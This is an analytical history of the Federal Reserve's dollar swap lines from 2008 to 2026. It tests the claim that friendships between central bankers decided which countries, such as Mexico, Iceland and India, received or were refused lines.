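Mexico is the best evidence that friendship affected who got a swap line. Its governor, Guillermo Ortiz, approached Fed officials at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October 2008. Large Mexican companies had made currency bets that lost money as the dollar rose. Euromoney's *Mexico* reports that the central bank had to auction more than $8 billion in mid-October, mainly because of losses at one supermarket chain, Comercial Mexicana, which had filed for bankruptcy.

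Ortiz said Mexico would use its own reserves for the immediate problem, but that a swap line would strengthen confidence in its economy. According to Sheets, Ortiz acknowledged that Mexican banks were not yet short of dollars and were, on balance, supplying dollars to the United States. Mexico's need was therefore much less obvious than Britain's or Japan's had been in September.

Sahasrabuddhe argues that trust in Ortiz helped to overcome doubts about Mexico. Sheets's colleagues told her that Sheets was close to Ortiz both personally and professionally. Other Fed officials described their own friendships with Ortiz and considered them necessary for the deal. Bernanke also stressed the importance of trusting the central bankers on the other side. A former New York Fed official who worked on the emerging-market lines told her there was "absolutely no substitute to interpersonal trust", and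 thought the lines would have been difficult to arrange without it.

She also asked why some Fed officials had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of going to the IMF. "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties," a former FOMC official replied.

The similar accounts from several people inside the Fed carry some weight, but these people spoke about ten years later, most of them anonymously. The dinner-party remark may have been a joke or a complaint, and it does not show whether Mexico would have gone without a line if Ortiz had stayed at home. Sheets had also given the committee a reason that applied to all four countries: they no longer saw themselves as clients of the IMF and would rather manage alone than ask it for help.

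In his 2019 interview, Sheets named strong relationships between policymakers as one of the major reasons the response to the crisis worked. He said these relationships had developed in Basel, the G7 and similar groups. But when the interviewer asked about the emerging-market lines, Sheets talked about contagion, the strength of these economies and the risk that they would have to sell Treasury securities quickly, and did not mention Ortiz.

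The transcript gives some support to both explanations. Fisher called Ortiz a "very good central bank governor", which Sahasrabuddhe quotes as "very good central banker". She also places the praise at the vote, although Fisher said it near the beginning of the discussion. Neither slip changes the meaning much. More importantly, Fisher was going through all four countries, having spent four years negotiating with them on trade. He called Mexico's importance obvious and mentioned national security and its economic ties with the United States before he praised its governor.

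Although Fisher thought well of Ortiz, he later asked Sheets how Ortiz justified the line. Sheets and Kohn relayed Ortiz's assurance that Mexico would use its own reserves as its "first, second, and third lines of defense". Nobody questioned whether he meant it, which is the clearest sign in the debate that the Fed trusted his word. He mostly kept it, and Mexico drew on the line only once, taking $3.2 billion in April 2009 as a precaution.

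The friendship probably got Ortiz a quick hearing and made his promise more credible, but it is less likely to have put Mexico on the list. Mexico borders the United States, had one of the largest emerging economies and already had a small swap line, so the Fed would probably have included it anyway. Mexico also got exactly the same terms as the other three countries, so the officials' trust in Ortiz did not lead them to waive the safeguards.

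The evidence for Brazil is thinner. A former head of its central bank, who took no part in the negotiations, supposed that the then governor, Henrique Meirelles, had benefited from his long career in American finance. Fisher called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot", but supported giving it a line because it produced about 40% of Latin America's output south of the Yucatán. A former Fed official who helped run the lines told Sahasrabuddhe that he or she did not know why Brazil had received one. In an earlier article, *Drawing the line*, Sahasrabuddhe had attributed the choice of the four countries to the Fed's ambiguous criteria and to politics, while noting that American banks' exposure to a country was a key predictor of who got a line.

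### The "insult" to the four countries

Sahasrabuddhe writes that Fisher and others thought denying the four countries a swap line would be "an insult to these four parties". If they did, that would be strong evidence for her argument, because it would mean that some members felt they could not decently refuse.

The Federal Reserve's transcript gives a different context for Fisher's remark, which was a reply to Lacker's proposal to lend against Treasury securities. Fisher thought it would be an insult to demand this collateral from central banks that had already agreed to let the Fed seize their other assets, and he saw no reason to treat Mexico differently from Canada in this respect. No one else called it an insult, although Kohn had just made a similar point about stigma.

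Fisher was also happy to have the protection the Fed had already obtained. He was surprised that Singapore had accepted the right of set-off, and said that if the Fed had got it, "I'd use it and pocket it".

The quotation is therefore little evidence of why the Fed chose these four countries. It shows that Fisher cared about their dignity and that such concerns affected the terms of the lines. But he was defending all four at once, and he knew them from trade talks, not from dinners in Basel. His other remark about pride, that borrowing from the IMF would be "beneath Lee Kuan Yew's dignity", concerned Singapore's founding prime minister, who was not a central banker. Sahasrabuddhe attributes that view to FOMC officials in general, but in the transcript only Fisher expresses it.

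Without the "insult", the debate provides no independent evidence that members felt unable to turn a friend down, so the case for personal ties in Mexico depends almost entirely on the interviews. These are still worth taking seriously, since officials would not necessarily mention a friendship in a transcribed meeting.

### South Korea's need for dollars

South Korea makes a useful comparison because it got the same line as Mexico on the same day and needed it much more.

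| Central bank | Dollar shortage, according to Fed staff in October 2008 | Use of the line | Personal ties that Sahasrabuddhe reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Less acute | One drawing of $3.2bn | Ortiz with Sheets, Bernanke and other Fed officials |
| Brazil | Significantly worse | None | A guess based on Meirelles's career in American finance |
| South Korea | Significantly worse | Just over $16bn at its peak, in early 2009 | None |
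| Singapore | Less acute | None | None |

South Korea held about $260 billion in reserves, more than eight times the size of its swap line. Joshua Aizenman, Yothin Jinjarek and Donghyun Park, whom Sheets and colleagues quote, found that the Bank of Korea spent heavily from these reserves in the currency market with little effect, and that some stability returned only after the agreement with the Fed.

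Naohiko Baba and Ilhyock Shim found that the Bank of Korea's dollar loans to banks eased strain in the won-dollar swap market when it funded them through the Fed's swap line, but not when it funded them from its own reserves. They suggest this was because the Fed's dollars effectively added to the country's reserves. Each dollar the Bank of Korea lent from its own holdings left it with less to cover the country's short-term foreign debts if conditions got worse.

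This is also the best reply to Stern's question about what reserves are for. A country can have plenty of reserves and still frighten investors by using them up. Ortiz made a similar argument when he asked for a swap line that Mexico did not plan to use, but there is evidence that South Korea's line worked.

Fisher argued for South Korea, saying it had been inordinately successful and got too little attention in discussions of its region. Neither he nor anyone else on the committee mentioned the country's central bank governor.

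## Iceland and India, which were refused

Sahasrabuddhe counts at least seven central banks that asked the Fed for a swap line and were turned down. Guillermo Ortiz's friendships may have helped Mexico get a line, which it barely used. Sahasrabuddhe argues that Iceland and India were refused because their governors lacked such friendships.

Iceland's refusal is much better documented than India's. Iceland's parliament appointed a Special Investigation Commission, whose 2010 report quotes letters between the governors. *The 2008 Icelandic Bank Collapse* (2018), published by the Centre for Political and Economic Research, reprints parts of these letters in English. Its main author, Hannes Gissurarson, sat on the supervisory board of Iceland's central bank until 2009 and thinks foreign governments treated the country brutally, so the documents he reprints are more reliable than his judgements.

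### Iceland's requests, March to October 2008

Three Icelandic banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, had grown to several times the size of Iceland's economy, mostly with money from abroad. Landsbanki also took deposits from British savers through accounts called Icesave. The banks owed euros, pounds and dollars, which the Central Bank of Iceland could not create.

In March 2008 the Central Bank of Iceland began asking other central banks for swap lines. Its chief governor, Davíð Oddsson, had been prime minister for thirteen years before joining the bank in 2005. According to the bank's *Currency swap agreements and attempts to reinforce the foreign exchange reserves* (2008), Denmark's central bank responded favourably. The Bank of England did too at first, and work began on a contract. Then the ECB said it would agree only after the IMF had assessed Iceland's economy and banks, and the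 Bank of England also asked for an assessment.

Oddsson recalled that Trichet wanted Iceland to enter a full IMF programme. Geithner called this offer "the Kiss of Death", because news that Iceland needed the IMF could start a run on its banks.

Oddsson had asked Geithner for a swap line of perhaps $2–3 billion. He hoped never to use it, and wanted only to show markets that Iceland could get foreign currency. On 14 April Geithner met Ingimundur Fridriksson, another of the Icelandic bank's three governors, in New York. Geithner had already discussed the request with the heads of the Bank of England, the ECB, the Swedish central bank and the BIS, all of whom were sceptical. He told Fridriksson that Iceland would need at least $10 billion, since markets would take anything smaller as a sign of weakness, but he did not rule out a line.

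The IMF finished its assessment the same day. It found the banks' position tight but manageable and supported Iceland's plan to seek swap lines. King turned Oddsson down anyway on 23 April. He wrote that the sum was very small next to what the banks might need, and that announcing it could draw attention to how little money Iceland had. The swap might look like "a political gesture rather than a credible financial strategy". He thought the only solution was to shrink the banks quickly. He promised to raise Iceland's problems with other governors at a dinner in Basel on 4 May.

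Sweden, Norway and Denmark did agree to help. On 16 May each promised up to €500 million in exchange for krónur, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Nordic central banks extend currency swap agreements* (2008). Stefan Ingves, the governor of the Swedish central bank, was so reluctant that Oddsson telephoned Iceland's prime minister, Geir Haarde, during a meeting and handed Ingves the phone. Haarde promised to press the banks to shrink and to control public spending.

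In June Oddsson wrote to Geithner again, saying that the size of a line mattered less than "the perception of strong allies". Geithner refused.

The Fed announced swap lines for Denmark, Norway and Sweden on 24 September. The Central Bank of Iceland says it had already asked for a similar line, and that the Fed had offered the others theirs on its own initiative. Oddsson wrote to Geithner that day that markets saw the Nordic countries as one group and might conclude that Iceland had been left "in the lurch". By Oddsson's account, Geithner replied by phone that the Scandinavians needed dollars and Iceland did not. The Icelandic banks had borrowed largely in Europe, which supports Geithner's point. A day later, Geithner gave his final answer that the Fed's help would be too small to make a difference.

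On 2 October, Oddsson asked the Fed again for a swap line. Dudley called back the next day to say that Iceland's banking sector was too big, but that the Fed might contribute to an IMF programme, especially if the ECB did. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed between 6 and 8 October.

### Two billion dollars against $170 billion

Sheets explained the refusal to the FOMC three weeks later, using it to illustrate the staff's rule that a swap line should be likely to help. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript, he said Iceland had wanted $1–2 billion, or 5–10% of its GDP, while its banks had liabilities of about $170 billion. The line would have covered about 1% of those liabilities. By his figures, the banks owed more than eight times Iceland's annual GDP.

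A small swap line can fail to stop a run, or even encourage one. Lenders stay if they believe the central bank can pay everyone who wants to leave. If it can pay only the first few, each lender has a reason to leave early.

Oddsson's estimate supports Sheets. In the *Transcript of Conversation between David Oddsson and Geir H. Haarde* (2018), recorded on 6 October, he tells the prime minister that the central bank could scrape together €500 million that day, which would help Kaupthing for four or five days but leave nothing for Landsbanki. At that rate, $2 billion, roughly €1.5 billion at the time, would have lasted Kaupthing about two weeks.

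Gissurarson objects that Oddsson had asked the Fed for only one part of a larger package, to which European central banks would also contribute. He adds that the small Nordic lines had worked for a while in May, when the cost of insurance against an Icelandic default fell at once, and that the Fed could easily have lent $10 billion if Iceland needed that much.

The May episode is the best evidence on Iceland's side, but the relief was short, and by early June markets had turned down sharply again, according to the Icelandic central bank. The larger sum, $10 billion, was about half of Iceland's GDP, and the central bank had only about €1.9 billion in reserves that spring. A loss on a swap was also much more likely in Iceland than in Mexico or Brazil. Iceland's banks did fail, and the króna had already lost 40% of its value between January and late September, according to a US embassy cable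 in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The Fed would have depended on the central bank's willingness to repay a debt several times its reserves.

The banks were probably insolvent as well as short of cash. Ordinary creditors eventually recovered about 30% of their claims on Glitnir and Kaupthing and 14% on Landsbanki. Depositors were paid first, and the collapse itself destroyed some of the banks' value, but the losses were still much larger than one would expect if the banks had needed only a temporary loan.

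The Fed kept giving the same reason, which also supports the arithmetic explanation. Geithner gave it in April and Dudley in October, and Sheets repeated it in a closed meeting, where he had no need to spare Oddsson's feelings.

The size of Iceland's banks does not fully explain the refusal, though. One Swiss bank, UBS, had assets worth almost five times Swiss GDP, and the Fed gave Switzerland unlimited dollars. Geithner complained to the FOMC that the Europeans had let their banking system get "very, very big" relative to GDP, with no plan for getting dollars in a crisis. The Fed helped them because their troubles threatened the United States, while Iceland's posed little or no threat. Bernanke wrote in his memoir that Iceland's banks had few ties to American ones, and Frederic Mishkin, who had left the Fed's board in 2008, told Gissurarson that Iceland wasn't important enough.

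Oddsson's last request came closest to testing these explanations. On 24 October he wrote to Geithner that the banking system had shrunk and that Iceland had reached an agreement with the IMF, which dealt with both of the Fed's stated objections. The Fed still refused. But Oddsson now emphasised a medium-term loan to help finance the government's economic programme, according to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, although his staff added that a swap would do if the Fed kept renewing it. The Fed had designed its swap lines to get banks through a shortage of dollars, not to finance a government's recovery. The American ambassador in Reykjavik, Carol van Voorst, recommended helping Iceland for strategic reasons, without success.

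### Lost trust in Oddsson

Sahasrabuddhe argues that Iceland was refused because other central bankers did not trust Oddsson, who made the request. A former Icelandic official told her that the Nordic central banks, King and Geithner had all lost confidence in him. He was a career politician with no training in economics, and other central bankers saw him as an outsider.

European central bankers were angry with Iceland. In late April Trichet learned that the Icelandic banks had borrowed almost €4 billion from the ECB through Luxembourg, partly against securities they had issued to one another. He telephoned Oddsson and called the securities "artificial". Oddsson later called them "love letters". At the BIS annual meeting in June, Ingves refused to greet Eirikur Gudnason, an Icelandic governor he had known for years. When the two were in the same lift, Ingves offered Gudnason his left hand.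 Ingves later told Gissurarson that he had been rude because Iceland had done none of the things it had promised in May.

But these quarrels came too late to explain the first refusals. Geithner said on 14 April that the proposed line was far too small, and King turned Oddsson down on 23 April. Trichet made his angry call two days later, and Ingves did not get his promises until May. King had doubts as early as 3 March, when he and his deputy, John Gieve, met the Icelanders and worried about the Icesave deposits and what a run would do. Gieve also suspected that a few businessmen were using the banks for their own purposes. These doubts were mainly about the banks, and any governor of Iceland's central bank would have had to answer them.

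Oddsson also had little trouble reaching Geithner. He called several times, and Geithner called back with his answer. Sahasrabuddhe reports no comparable contact for the governors of Denmark and Norway, whose central banks got swap lines.

Personal ties probably also worked against Iceland, by helping central bankers exchange views about it. Geithner had consulted four of his colleagues before he met Fridriksson. The Icelandic central bank suspected that the Bank of England had asked for an IMF assessment because the ECB had. Charles Coombs's friends had vouched for him to a sceptical governor of the Bank of England in 1962, but in 2008 a similar circle of central bankers spread doubts about Iceland, which were largely justified.

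Gissurarson emphasizes the Basel dinner of 4 May and thinks the major central banks hardened their position after it. This is an inference, because the conversation was confidential. King had already refused eleven days before the dinner.

Trust made the clearest difference to the Nordic lines. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had promised Iceland the same amount on the same day. After the collapse, the Central Bank of Iceland (2008) announced on 14 October that it had drawn €200 million each from Denmark and Norway. It drew nothing from Sweden. Ingves, the Swedish governor, felt the most deceived of the three, and according to Sahasrabuddhe he let Iceland draw only once the IMF was involved. Iceland had also not met the conditions, which gave him a reason to refuse that did not depend on his opinion of Oddsson.

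Oddsson was not the only person at the central bank who gave others cause for doubt. According to the Red Deer Advocate's *Icelandic’s former PM, central bank chief faulted in bank meltdown*, the official inquiry found that staff had forgotten to extend a $500 million loan agreement with the BIS. The BIS refused their late request.

A governor with close friends at the Fed would probably have been refused too, because he would have been asking on behalf of the same banks. He might have handled Sweden better and drawn its €500 million sooner. By Oddsson's estimate, that would have kept Kaupthing going for another four or five days.

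### The comparison with New Zealand

Sahasrabuddhe points out that New Zealand received a line even though it was also small and had weaker banking ties to the United States than almost any other applicant. She gives the amount as $25 billion, but it was $15 billion according to both the Fed's transcript and its announcement. Either sum is large for a country of about four million people.

At an FOMC meeting in March 2006, Dino Kos, who then ran the New York Fed's markets group, apologised for showing a chart that included the currencies of Iceland and New Zealand. He said that Greenspan had chided him before for bringing up New Zealand, and that Iceland had about a tenth of Brooklyn's population. Bernanke joked that he would like a full report on Iceland.

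New Zealand's swap line shows that the Fed did not apply its test of importance evenly. Dudley recommended the line because banks operating there needed dollars and it would complement the lines of other rich countries. Sheets had set out his criteria mainly to explain which emerging economies were chosen, and nobody asked whether New Zealand met them.

The comparison with New Zealand supports the argument about trust less, because Sahasrabuddhe names no friendship between its governor and anyone at the Fed. A more obvious difference from Iceland is that nobody at the meeting suggested that lenders had lost confidence in New Zealand's banks, or that $15 billion would be too little to help. New Zealand never drew on its line.

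### India's narrower miss

The Fed's case against India was much weaker. India's GDP was above $1 trillion, like those of Mexico, Brazil and South Korea. American banks had far more at stake there than in several countries that got a swap line, and India was among the fifteen economies with the largest dollar shortages.

Sheets told the FOMC that wherever it drew the line, some country just outside would say it was very similar to those inside. India was the next country he could make a case for. His reasons for leaving it out were that its financial system was less developed than those of the chosen four and less integrated with the rest of the world's. Integration is a sensible test, since a country whose banks deal little with foreigners is less likely to spread its troubles abroad, but it is not clear that Brazil, one of the four, passed it. A former Fed staff member who helped run the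 lines told Sahasrabuddhe that Brazil, too, was "quite closed up at the time" and that the state owned most of its banks.

She therefore looks for a personal explanation. Duvvuri Subbarao became governor of the Reserve Bank of India in September 2008, after serving as finance secretary, a senior government post. The first thing he told her about his time as governor was that he was not a career central banker. In Basel, he said, emerging economies had a formal meeting, but the rich countries' dinners were by invitation only. A handful of G7 officials had often settled the main decisions before an international meeting began, and the others learned of them only afterwards.

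A former governor from a third country told Sahasrabuddhe that Subbarao and Bernanke got on well enough but lacked the familiarity that makes such a request easy to raise. Others outside the United States thought this lack of familiarity had hurt India's chances. One of them sensed quiet frustration in Subbarao's memoir that the Fed had never clearly explained its refusal. Paul Tucker was surprised to hear of the refusal and recalls saying, "But India will be a power!"

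This is weaker evidence than the interviews about Mexico, in which Fed officials described their own friendships with Ortiz. Most of the people who blamed the lack of a personal bond worked outside the Fed, so they were poorly placed to know why its staff had stopped at four countries. According to Sahasrabuddhe's earlier paper, neither Subbarao nor Bernanke expressed this view.

Subbarao had been in office for less than two months when the FOMC voted, which left him little time to make friends. But a governor evidently did not need a close friend at the Fed to get a line. Shirakawa was also new that year, and South Korea and Singapore got lines although Sahasrabuddhe reports no friendships for either.

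Personal ties could still have helped India more than Iceland, because the Fed's objection to India was a matter of degree. Ortiz visited Fed officials and made his case before the FOMC considered the list. An Indian governor whom they knew equally well might have persuaded the staff to recommend five countries instead of four. Adding India after the staff had recommended four would have been harder, because the Treasury, the State Department and the FOMC were reluctant to go further. No available document shows that India was refused because its governor was less well connected.

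### Japan's dollar line for India

India did have a dollar swap line with the Bank of Japan, and Sahasrabuddhe credits it to trust between Shirakawa and Subbarao. Shirakawa told her, "I like him, and he's extremely intelligent," and Subbarao said he had dealt with Shirakawa more closely than with any Japanese official he met as finance secretary. She adds that Japan took a greater risk by lending dollars instead of yen, especially since the rupee was not convertible.

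Sahasrabuddhe places the line in 2008 but gives no month. Subbarao became governor that September, so his dealings with Shirakawa as a fellow governor can explain the line only if the two central banks agreed on it in the last four months of the year. If they signed it earlier, the credit belongs to his predecessor, Y. V. Reddy, or to the two governments. Shirakawa also spoke highly of Reddy, so a personal tie may have helped even then, but it would not be the friendship with Subbarao that Sahasrabuddhe emphasises.

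She does not give the size of the line either, so it is hard to tell whether it could have replaced $30 billion from the Fed. The Bank of Japan also provided dollar lines to Indonesia and South Korea. Shirakawa's regard for Subbarao could explain only the line to India, while a policy of supporting other Asian economies would explain all three.

### The other applicants

Sahasrabuddhe's book also lists Chile, the Dominican Republic, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey among the countries the Fed refused, and her earlier paper adds Hungary and Russia. The Fed blacked out the names of several applicants in the published transcript, though not Iceland's, so the dates of their requests are hard to check.

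Some of these refusals are easy to explain. Sheets wanted Europe's emerging economies to go to the ECB, which had already given Hungary a €5 billion facility. According to Sahasrabuddhe, the Dominican Republic, Indonesia and Peru had less severe dollar shortages than other applicants.

Chile was refused a swap line even though Fisher, on the FOMC, was sympathetic. He called it "tiny" but said it was the only other country he would ever consider. Sheets spoke of a Chilean request as something that might still come, so the refusal probably came later.

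Indonesian officials approached Bernanke and Geithner during IMF and G20 meetings. One of the Indonesians told Sahasrabuddhe that Geithner had brusquely advised them to get their own house in order first. The official was not especially surprised that the Fed said no, since Indonesia did not really fit its criteria, but thought central bankers should not talk to each other that way.

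## The same lines with different people, 2010 to 2026

The Fed let all fourteen of its crisis swap lines expire on 1 February 2010. It reopened five of them that May, made those five permanent in 2013 and relied on them again in 2020. By 2020 almost everyone who had negotiated the original lines had left office, so the later history helps test how much the lines depended on those people.

| Decision | Fed | ECB | Bank of England | Bank of Japan |
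|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010: reopen five lines | Ben Bernanke | Jean-Claude Trichet | Mervyn King | Masaaki Shirakawa |
| November 2011: cut the price | Bernanke | Mario Draghi | King | Shirakawa |
| October 2013: make the five lines permanent | Bernanke | Draghi | Mark Carney | Haruhiko Kuroda |
| March 2020: cut the price again and add nine temporary lines | Jerome Powell | Christine Lagarde | Carney, then Andrew Bailey | Kuroda |

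### Trichet's appeal in May 2010

By the spring of 2010, investors doubted that Greece and some other euro-area governments could pay their debts. They also worried about the European banks that had lent to these governments. Longer-term dollar loans in Europe became very expensive or unavailable.

Trichet telephoned Bernanke on Saturday 8 May, and the same day the FOMC's secretariat called a videoconference for Sunday morning. The notice, Luecke's *Arrangements for a Videoconference on May 9, 2010* (2010), mentions participants who would join from the BIS. Some Fed officials were therefore in Basel that weekend and could talk to foreign colleagues in person.

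Bernanke told the committee that Trichet had made "a personal appeal to reopen the swaps that we had before". King and Shirakawa had telephoned that morning with the same request. The committee's call was due to start at 11:15 am, and members unanimously approved five swap lines. At 9:15 that evening the Federal Reserve announced lines for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It announced Japan's a day later.

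Bernanke's account of the calls is better evidence than most of the interviews, because he gave it at the time and King and Shirakawa later confirmed it. Sahasrabuddhe argues that the lines could not have reopened without Bernanke's ties to the other three governors, and that these ties mattered especially because the lines were no longer needed. Shirakawa told her that the Fed saw no need for a Japanese line and that the European crisis had not affected Japan. His close relationship with Bernanke made it much simpler to ask for one.

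Her argument fits Japan better than the euro area, where banks clearly needed dollars. The ECB borrowed from the Fed on 11 May, two days after the vote. The Fed also reopened five lines, although Bernanke reported only three calls. According to Yale New Bagehot, the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan had asked directly, but Switzerland and Canada got lines too. Trichet's call probably explains why the committee met on a Sunday, but it explains the choice of partners less well. The Fed chose the four central banks whose lines it had made unlimited in October 2008, and added Canada.

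The terms were mostly the same as before. Canada could borrow up to $30 billion and the other four as much as they wanted, at one percentage point above the expected overnight rate (OIS), for up to 88 days at a time. Dudley, who by then ran the New York Fed, defended the lack of a limit because he thought a fixed amount might increase demand by making banks worry about the money running out.

The committee also discussed Poole's old objection that the ECB and the euro area's national central banks could use their own dollar reserves, which totaled just over $150 billion. Bernanke answered that both the ECB and the Fed wanted to keep reserves for currency intervention separate from the dollars that central banks lent to commercial banks. He also valued the swaps as a symbol of cooperation that would raise confidence.

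The Fed had become more careful about politics. Michelle Smith, its communications director, warned that anything it seemed to keep secret would fuel speculation in Congress. According to the Fed's minutes, the committee agreed to publish the contracts and to report each week how much each central bank had borrowed. The weekly figures covered only part of what Alan Grayson had asked Bernanke in 2009, because they listed the central banks but not the commercial banks that received the dollars.

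### What the swap lines could not do for the euro area

Euro area banks were short of cash, but governments there might also be unable to pay their debts, which three-month dollar loans to banks could not fix. Members of the FOMC therefore emphasised that reopening the lines should depend on strong action by European authorities to repair public finances and support markets. The resolution authorised Bernanke to agree to the lines but did not include this condition. Bernanke assured the members that Trichet understood the Fed's concerns.

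On 10 May the European Union announced a plan to lend to euro-area governments, and the ECB said it would buy government bonds. Interest rates on the weakest governments' debt fell noticeably, then rose again.

Banks borrowed little through the reopened swap lines at first, and in October 2011 only about $2 billion was outstanding. On 30 November the Fed and its five partners cut the margin over the overnight index swap (OIS) rate from one percentage point to half a point, and by December the total was close to $100 billion. It peaked at $109 billion in February 2012, of which the ECB owed $90 billion.

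On a loan of $10 billion for 84 days, the cut saved about $12 million. It does not fully explain the increase, because borrowing dollars in the private market had also become more expensive. Bernanke also expected a lower price to reduce the stigma of using the lines. Beckner reported from the Fed's minutes that several policymakers feared the change would make the Fed look more worried than it was, and that some pointed out it could not replace further action by European governments.

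Trichet had left the ECB a month before the price cut, so the lines he had asked Bernanke to reopen were used most heavily under his successor, Mario Draghi. Price and market conditions explain the timing much better than anyone's friendship with Bernanke does.

### Sheets's case for permanent lines

The Fed could have avoided the weekend call by adopting a proposal that Nathan Sheets made to the FOMC in November 2009, while the crisis lines were still running. He proposed turning the lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland into standing lines, with no expiry date. He also suggested enlarging the small lines that Canada and Mexico already had under their agreement with the United States, because leaving them unchanged might strain relations.

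Sheets's main argument was that if the next crisis came in eight or ten years, the staff in New York who had done the work might have moved to other jobs. His colleagues had to "pretty much figure these things out from scratch" in 2007 and 2008, and their successors would have to do the same. He thought the Fed could expand from four lines to fourteen fairly easily, but that going from none to four would be hard.

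James Bullard, the president of the St Louis Fed, asked whether it would not be difficult to renegotiate later with the countries that would lose their lines. Sheets accepted that these countries could reasonably expect help again if a crisis came within a year or two. After eight or ten years, he thought, the world would look different and they could no longer assume they would get it.

Yellen and Rosengren wanted a larger group. Rosengren feared that a short list would stigmatise South Korea and others, who wanted a line partly to show markets that the Fed trusted them. Bullard imagined Asian countries seeing that the Fed had included a country as small as Switzerland and saying, "This is an old club that you guys have been fostering for years". Sheets defended the inclusion of Canada and Mexico partly by citing their closeness to the United States, and Bernanke joked that "the North American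 location is hard to change".

The committee decided nothing, and the lines lapsed three months later. May 2010 was too soon to tell whether Sheets was right to worry, because Bernanke, Kohn and Sheets were all still at the Fed and the old contracts had expired only a few months earlier.

### The five standing lines and Mexico's omission

In November 2011, when they cut the price, the six central banks also agreed that each could borrow any of the others' currencies. The Fed's five lines became part of a network of fifteen, one for each pair of banks. The Fed never borrowed through the network. In October 2013 the six made all the lines standing arrangements, and the limit on Canada's dollar line was soon removed.

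Trichet, King and Shirakawa had all left office by then. According to Sahasrabuddhe, the push for permanent lines came largely from the Fed rather than from a partner's request. The FOMC's discussion was short and its vote was unanimous.

Mexico was no longer on the list. Fisher, who had praised Guillermo Ortiz in 2008, asked his colleagues to tell the Mexicans before telling others, because Mexico was sensitive about being treated any differently from Canada. Other officials replied that the Fed did not normally give such notice.

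Sahasrabuddhe links Mexico's omission to the departure of Sheets, who was close to Ortiz and had proposed a larger Mexican line in 2009. But the Fed had already left Mexico out in May 2010, when Sheets still worked there. Officials agreed then to explain the omission only if asked. Mexico kept its small older line, which the Fed had extended for another year in April 2010. By 2013 the FOMC was converting existing temporary lines, and Mexico did not have one.

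Ortiz's departure is slightly better evidence for personal ties. He left the Bank of Mexico at the end of 2009, a month before the crisis line expired, but the Fed would probably have dropped Mexico even if he had stayed. Mexico had barely used its line, and the Fed dropped eight other central banks at the same time, including Australia's and Sweden's.

### March 2020

The next worldwide rush for dollars came in March 2020, when governments closed much of the economy to slow COVID-19. This was a little over ten years after Sheets warned about a crisis eight or ten years away.

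Some commentators wondered whether Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, had the standing abroad to organise a response. Sahasrabuddhe describes him as something of an outsider. He was a lawyer who had worked in private equity and government, and he had been wary of how the Fed's interventions distort credit markets. Several central bankers had told her that the 2008 response might have looked very different under another chair. Some gave the example of Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures American bank deposits and worried more about moral hazard than Bernanke did.

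Powell's Fed nevertheless did much the same as Bernanke's, but faster. On Sunday 15 March the six central banks cut the price of dollars to a quarter of a percentage point above OIS. They also began offering 84-day loans every week, alongside their one-week loans. On 19 March the Fed opened temporary lines for nine more central banks, and a day later the standing partners said they would offer one-week loans every day.

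The total outstanding reached about $449 billion in late May 2020, roughly three quarters of the 2008 peak. The Bank of Japan owed half of it and the ECB about a third. South Korea borrowed the most of the nine temporary partners, nearly $19 billion. Brazil, Sweden and New Zealand borrowed nothing.

Sahasrabuddhe concludes that Powell's relationships mattered much less in 2020 because the standing lines already existed. This seems right, although Powell had been on the Fed's board since 2012 and had led it for two years, so he had had time to meet his counterparts. Lagarde had been at the ECB for less than five months, but many central bankers knew her as the former head of the IMF.

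Britain is a cleaner test because Mark Carney's last day as governor of the Bank of England was 15 March, the day of the announcement, and Andrew Bailey replaced him the next day. The Bank borrowed tens of billions of dollars in the following weeks. Bailey had long experience at the Bank and probably had contacts at the Fed, but he did not need to ask anyone for a line.

The nine temporary lines of March 2020 are more informative than the standing ones, because the Fed had no agreement in force for them. It chose the same nine central banks whose lines it had ended in 2010 and gave each exactly twice its final limit from 2008. Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden got $60 billion each, while Denmark, New Zealand and Norway got $30 billion each. The Fed evidently started from the old list, since friendships between central bankers would not explain why all nine limits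 doubled.

Sheets was right that a few standing lines would be easy to expand. He was too pessimistic about the countries that had lost their lines, since all of them got them back after ten years. No new country joined them, and India, which Sheets had placed just below the cut-off in 2008, still had no line with the Fed.

This makes the influence of personal ties both smaller and more lasting than the interviews suggest. Mexico did not need a governor with friends in Washington in 2020, because it had been a partner before. If Ortiz's friendships helped to put Mexico on the first list, they were still helping it ten years after he retired. But the economic reasons for choosing these countries had not changed much either, so the repetition of the list does not show whether personal ties or economic reasons mattered in 2008.

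On 31 March 2020 the Fed created a different facility for central banks without swap lines. It let them borrow dollars against Treasury securities they kept at the New York Fed, much as Lacker and Rosengren had proposed in October 2008. Indonesia's central bank soon announced that it had access to $60 billion. One of the Indonesian officials whom Geithner had rebuffed in 2008 told Sahasrabuddhe that relations improved when Yellen became chair and listened more closely, but Indonesia got access to the Fed's dollars through the new facility.

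Personal ties were still useful where no written arrangement existed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments wanted to agree on financial sanctions before Russia learned of them. Yellen, by then Treasury secretary, was still studying the details. The president of the European Commission asked Draghi, by then Italy's prime minister, to settle them with her, and they reached agreement by the evening. This account comes from an EU official who was waiting for the result, so it is weak evidence of what Draghi and Yellen discussed. But they had known each other as central bankers, and no written agreement covered the sanctions they were negotiating.

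### Doubts about the Fed since 2025

The FOMC reauthorises the standing lines every year and could end them, as the Fed ended most of Charles Coombs's network in the 1990s. In *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank*, Wang (2026) calls the Fed the world's de facto central bank, but no treaty obliges it to act as one.

After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, some European officials began to ask whether they could still rely on the Fed for dollars. They had more reason to ask after 31 July 2026, when the US Treasury and Japan's finance ministry bought yen together for the first time since 1998. The Treasury paid partly by selling euros and did not tell the Europeans beforehand.

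Ammon News' *Europe's central bankers fear more turbulence in testy U.S. relations* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on comments from more than half a dozen officials at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole. "You always pick up the phone and give heads-up," one of them complained. Others thought the lack of notice might have been an oversight, since such transactions are so rare.

Some officials feared that political interference could eventually affect the swap lines. One imagined Trump deciding that the Europeans were exploiting the United States, after which the lines "could be gone overnight". But the officials had seen no hint of this and expected the lines to continue. Fed policymakers promised to honour all their commitments, and a Treasury official confirmed that the Fed makes decisions about swap lines.

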